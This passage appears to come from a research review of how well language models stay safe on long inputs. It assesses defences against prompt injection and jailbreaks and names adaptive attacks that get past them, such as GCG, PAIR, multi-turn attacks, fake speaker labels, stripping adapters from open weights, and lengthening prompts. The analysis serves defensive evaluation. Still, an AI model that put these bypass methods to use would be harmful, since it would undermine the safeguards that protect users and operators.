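The researchers also tested whether long safety examples are necessary, or whether a model can learn to be safe on long documents from ordinary short safety examples and general long-document training. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this combination helped only a little when the short examples came from two widely used public datasets. For a closer comparison, the researchers used their own questions and safe answers but removed the long context. This also helped less than keeping the long context.

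This is fairly good evidence that safety on short prompts does not automatically carry over to long ones, but it does not isolate the effect of length. When the harmful material is in the document, removing the document also removes the danger the model was supposed to recognise. A better control would replace each document with a short version that keeps the harmful passage.

The test is also easier than real use. The model chooses among four prepared answers, so the test can show that it recognises the safe one, but not that it would write a safe answer on its own. The researchers also cut longer inputs to 32,000 tokens by removing text from the middle, which might sometimes have removed the harmful passage.

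Results on planted instructions are similar. The fine-tuned model MetaSecAlign 8B resisted them in a paper's abstract but mostly not in the full paper. *LongSafety* suggests trying to fix this by training on long documents that contain planted instructions, although an instruction to approve a candidate looks much less suspicious than a harmful request.

### Adaptive attacks and long inputs

Developers need to test their defences against adaptive attacks because an attacker who fails will usually try something else. Testing against old attacks shows only whether a defence would have stopped people who didn't know about it. Lowet and Kurzeja note that several defences that stopped nearly all automated attacks failed when people attacked them over several turns.

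The evidence on both adaptive attacks and length is patchy:

| Defence | Longest inputs tested | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Tens of thousands of tokens | None in LongPIBench |
| Attention steering | Short requests with an image | None reported |
| Hijacking Suppression | Short requests with a suffix | None in the main results |
| AttentionSwitch | Short prompts | GCG and PAIR |
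| Constitutional adapters | 65,536 tokens of added text | PAIR and multi-turn attacks, without the added text |
| Fine-tuning with input cleaning | About 8,000 tokens | Made-up speaker labels |
| *LongSafety* training | 32,000 tokens | None in the main results |

Li and colleagues say they evaluate their defences against adaptive adversaries, but their reported results use an image made without accounting for the defences. An attacker could recalculate the image with steering switched on. Made-up labels are a reasonable response to input cleaning, but they don't test the fine-tuning, because the model had seen similar labels in training.

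Lowet and Kurzeja did not test an attacker who can calculate gradients through the adapter. They argue that their defence is meant for models that users can reach only through an operator's interface, where an attacker would not be able to do this. That is reasonable for a commercial service but less reassuring for an open-weight model, because an attacker could leave the adapter out.

No defence in the table has been tested against an adaptive attack on a long input. This matters because an attacker can easily change the length of a prompt. An attacker who finds that a model resists 48 hostile examples can try 500, or can send 200,000 tokens to a model trained on 32,000-token inputs. A useful test would let the attacker choose the prompt's length as well as its wording, and would report the refusal rate for harmless prompts of the same length.
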